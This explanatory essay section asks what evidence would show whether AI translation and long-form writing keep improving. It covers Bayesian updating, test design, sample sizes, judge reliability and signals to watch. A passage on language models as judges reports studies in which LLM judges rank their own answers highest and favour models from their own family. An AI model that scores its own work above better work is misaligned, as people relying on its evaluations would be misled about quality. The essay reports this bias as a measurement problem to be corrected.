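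The date of that forecast has arrived, but no published result shows whether it was right. The 2026 tests of Lara 3 compared it only with other machines, and Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, which was online in September 2026, still calls human expertise "the final arbiter of quality". A new time-to-edit average from the same kinds of job would be more informative than any of the curves. An average near 1.1 seconds would support the straight line. One near 1.6 would mean progress had slowed, though it couldn't show whether the curve would ever reach one second.

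## What evidence would show whether the trend continues?

A new time-to-edit average would help show whether progress is continuing or levelling off, because the competing curves predict different values for it. Most news about language models is less useful because it would be about as likely in either case. The more a result's likelihood differs between the two cases, the more it should change someone's estimate.

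### How far one result should move an estimate

Suppose a reader gives even odds to two outcomes. In one, models match the best professionals at long-form writing and translation within three years. In the other, progress levels off below that point. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result on those odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if progress continues ÷ chance of the result if it levels off)

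The table applies the rule to four possible results. The chances are illustrative, and each row starts again from 50%.

| Result within three years | Chance if progress continues | Chance if it levels off | New probability that it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record on a saturated test | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A repeated blind win over top professionals on fresh, long texts | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| No such win | 70% | 97% | 42% |
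| A similar win in a careless test | 30% | 20% | 60% |

Developers will probably keep setting records on old tests whether or not the trend continues. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes one popular test, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" by the best systems. Another high score on it would be weak evidence about the next three years.

Even if progress continues, a win in the blind translation test has only an estimated 30% chance of happening, because someone has to organise and pay for the test. The lack of a win would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau. If progress levels off, the estimated chance is 3% rather than zero, because even a careful test can give the wrong result. A careless test is more likely to do so, and a model that has stopped improving may still win if the translators are rushed or the judges can't read the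 source. A second win would add much evidence only if the test used different texts and judges, since the same flaw could otherwise explain both wins.

### What a good test would need

The texts have to be new to the models. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test items private and having an independent party audit the tasks and results. Organisers can collect recent texts for translation, as WMT does. For fiction, they could give writers and models the same short brief and leave the subject and plot open. Some texts should be thousands of words long.

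The organisers should define the human group precisely, for example as literary translators with at least three published books. Participants should have their usual pay, deadlines, reference works and editor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how much time participants had. Participants must work without AI, although many translators now normally use it. The model should submit one text per task, as each person does.

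Hiding who wrote each text may not prevent bias, because judges can often recognise a chatbot's style. After each choice, organisers could ask judges which text they think a model wrote. If judges prefer the human text only when they guess correctly, they may be marking the other text down because they think a model wrote it, rather than for the quality of its prose.

To measure a trend, the organisers have to repeat the test in several languages with each new generation of models. Zouhar and colleagues point out that human scores from separate campaigns aren't on a common scale, so judges must score the older models again alongside the new ones. Because companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, at least one entrant should be an openly available model that anyone can still run years later.

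The judges should also count severe errors. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation calls a translation publishable if it has no major or critical errors. Judges could report the share of each side's texts that meets that standard.

Such a test is expensive, but it would stay relevant after benchmarks saturate. Some practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how they use benchmarks, value human evaluation for this reason.

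### How many comparisons it takes

A model that wins 62% of its comparisons with professionals has odds of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63 to 1. That is a log-odds lead of 0.49, or about 85 Elo points. If each generation added another 0.49, the win rate would rise from 50% to 62%, then to 73% and 81%.

Small leads need large tests. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If judges truly prefer one side with probability p, the number of independent comparisons needed is:

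n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.55, this is (1.398/0.05)², or about 780.

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 62% | 130 |
| 70% | 50 |

The comparisons must be independent. If ten judges each read the same 78 pairs, they make 780 choices, but their choices about any one pair will tend to agree. If the correlation between those choices is 0.3, the 780 choices provide only as much information as 780/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 210, independent ones. That is enough to detect a 60% preference but not a 55% one.

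Reading time is the main obstacle to testing longer work. At 250 words a minute, two 5,000-word stories take 40 minutes to read, so 780 pairs would take 520 hours. The same number of pairs of 90,000-word novels would take about 9,400 hours. A test with 50 pairs of novels would still take 600 hours, and it could reliably detect a lead only if it were about 70 to 30 or more.

Comparing rates of severe errors requires even larger samples, because such errors are rare. To tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, judges would have to check about 2,300 texts from each side.

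### Judging work better than one's own

This arithmetic holds only if judges can recognise the better text. Zouhar and colleagues note that judging a translation expertly often takes as much skill as producing it. Less skilled judges recognise some good work but miss a lot.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges mark the same errors in a translation. Three professional linguists marked the errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 rounds. The table shows the share of errors in a linguist's report that other judges also marked.

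| Judge | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 47% | 65% |
| Native Russian speakers with excellent English but no translation training | 39% | 56% |
| WMT's annotators | 12% | 27% |
| Three language models, with their reports merged | 60% | 82% |

WMT asks its annotators for an overall score as well as error marks, so they may have noticed some problems without marking them. Still, they left nearly three-quarters of the serious errors unmarked, which suggests that specialists would judge the contest's entries more harshly. Specialists might not rank human translations higher, though, because annotators miss errors in those too.

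Specialists also disagree with one another. In the same study, two linguists agreed 75.3% of the time on which of two translations was better. If one translation is better and the linguists err independently, each is right about 85.6% of the time, because 0.856² + 0.144² ≈ 0.753. These errors would reduce a true preference of 55% to a measured 53.6%, and detecting it would take about 1,550 comparisons instead of 780.

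Human annotators agree least on fine distinctions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared annotators' independent reports on a scale where 1 means that all the marked errors overlap. Agreement was 0.45 on major errors, 0.33 on minor ones and 0.10 on which passages had no errors. As translation systems improve, their ranking depends increasingly on minor errors, and so on the fine distinctions that annotators judge least consistently.

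When judges disagree about which of two texts is better, the texts can be equally good, one judge can have missed something, or the judges' tastes can differ. Showing judges the same pairs again a few weeks later would help distinguish these cases. A judge who keeps changing their choice probably can't see a difference. If judges repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they have different tastes, as trained writers and general readers do about fiction. Organisers should then report each group's preference separately.

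Testing judges on pairs of texts with a known difference in quality would show how well they detect such differences. In a simple version by Kim and colleagues, native speakers preferred a clean translation to a deliberately damaged one 99.8% of the time. A harder version would pair a professional's draft with the same text after a good editor had improved it. If judges choose the edited version 75% of the time but split evenly between the model and the professional, the difference between model and professional is probably smaller than the effect of the edit. If they can't spot the edit either, their even split is weak evidence that the model matches the professional.

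### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap and thorough. Popov and colleagues estimate that one professional would cost $48,920 to assess 10,000 passages, compared with $1,720 for their merged models. The models also marked more of the linguists' errors than another linguist did, but they agreed with the linguists less often (69.3% of the time) about which translation was better. LLM judges can also compare models on old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judges predicted newer models' capabilities better by choosing between pairs of answers than by scoring each answer separately, and that the choice of judge mattered little.

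LLM judges are much less reliable for comparing models with people. On the difficult texts that Zouhar and colleagues collected, all six LLM judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translations, with averages of 84 and 77, but human annotators ranked the human translations first. One judge, Qwen 3.7 Flash, scored its own translations highest and those of Qwen 3.7 Plus second, although its own met the contributors' rules on only about 7% of the texts.

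LLM judges can favour their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from the same family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises other research showing that order, length and emotional tone affect judges' choices.

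Some apparent self-preference occurs because the judge can't tell which answer is right. Suppose an LLM judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one on 40 of 100 hard questions. If it also prefers a similar model's wrong answers on 34 of them, only six cases point to favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison. Inability to judge an answer is also a problem, however. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judge answers better when they can answer the question themselves, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that they judge responses less accurately when they can't improve them. An LLM judge is therefore likely to miss the errors that models make most often.

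Smaller scoring programs have a similar weakness among good translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three that score a translation against its source text. Their scores agreed closely over a large pool of translations, because all three could separate usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations people had rated best, the programs' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. When the researchers used two of the programs to select translations from English into Kazakh, 51 of the 198 selections were in Russian.

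WMT's 2026 data could be used to check an LLM judge against people. They include edited machine translations and, in seven language pairs, human translations written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM judge to rank all the entries. Edited machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for human translations from scratch. The judge may have rewarded polish or penalised people for departing from the structure of the source, and only human scores for the same translations can show which.

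### Evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's taste

Specific rules make judging easier because the judge only has to check for a problem that someone else has identified. With the contributors' rules, LLM judges put about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as human annotators did, compared with about 67% without them. Self-preference also shrank for most judges. For Gemma 4, it fell from 27.6% to 8.9% of the maximum. However, rules don't cover faults that nobody anticipated, and they can't be used to decide which of two good novels is better.

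Another measure is how well readers understand a translation. Without anyone having to grade the translation, people who know only Czech could read it and answer questions that a bilingual person had written from the English source, such as whether the two new nurses are men or women. A reader misled by "sestry" would get this wrong. If each reader answers one question, detecting a rise from 80% to 85% correct would take about 900 readers per version. For translated instructions, researchers could count how many people complete a repair. Comprehension tests don't measure style, though, and a translator could raise the score by simplifying the text.

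Real-world outcomes can reveal an advantage that no judge could explain. The fundraising experiment measured how much money people gave. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that anyone deploying a system must test it on the actual work, because tests of separate abilities can't replace this. A publisher could give each reader one of two unlabelled novels at random and count how many finish each one. Sales figures would be weaker evidence, because they also depend on price, publicity and the author's fame. Even a well-designed outcome test can reward the wrong thing, as when false claims persuade as well as true ones.

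Models could also criticise each other's work in front of a weaker judge, an approach that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies. One model could defend a translation while another pointed out errors the judge would have missed. But the more persuasive model might win with false criticisms, so people would still need to check the disputed passages.

### Signals to watch for

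The table lists results that could appear in the next few years.

| Signal | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models repeatedly beat admired professionals in blind tests on fresh, long texts | Continuation | A plateau below that level would rarely produce this |
| Each generation gains about as much in log-odds against the same professional group | Continuation | Progress is steady even if the percentage steps shrink |
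| Skilled human checkers find fewer severe errors in each generation | Continuation | Reliability is improving as well as average quality |
| Contributors need far more than ten attempts to find a text that most models mistranslate | Continuation | Shared weaknesses are becoming rarer |
| Two new generations do no better than the last, and the judges can reliably spot an editor's improvements | Plateau | The judges would probably have noticed a substantial gain |
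| Win rates rise for short passages but not for stories or books | Plateau in long-form work | Better sentences aren't producing better long texts |
| Editors improve new models' drafts as much as they improved old ones | Plateau | The drafts aren't getting closer to finished work |
| A model sets a record on a saturated test | Almost none | This is likely in either case |
| A model gets a higher score from an LLM judge | Little | The judge may prefer a style like its own |
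| A general capability index rises | Little | Mathematics and code may account for the rise |
| A model's brilliant poem or silly mistake becomes famous | Almost none | Someone picked it from a very large number of outputs |
| A model ties with professionals over 100 comparisons | Little | The test would usually miss a 55% preference |
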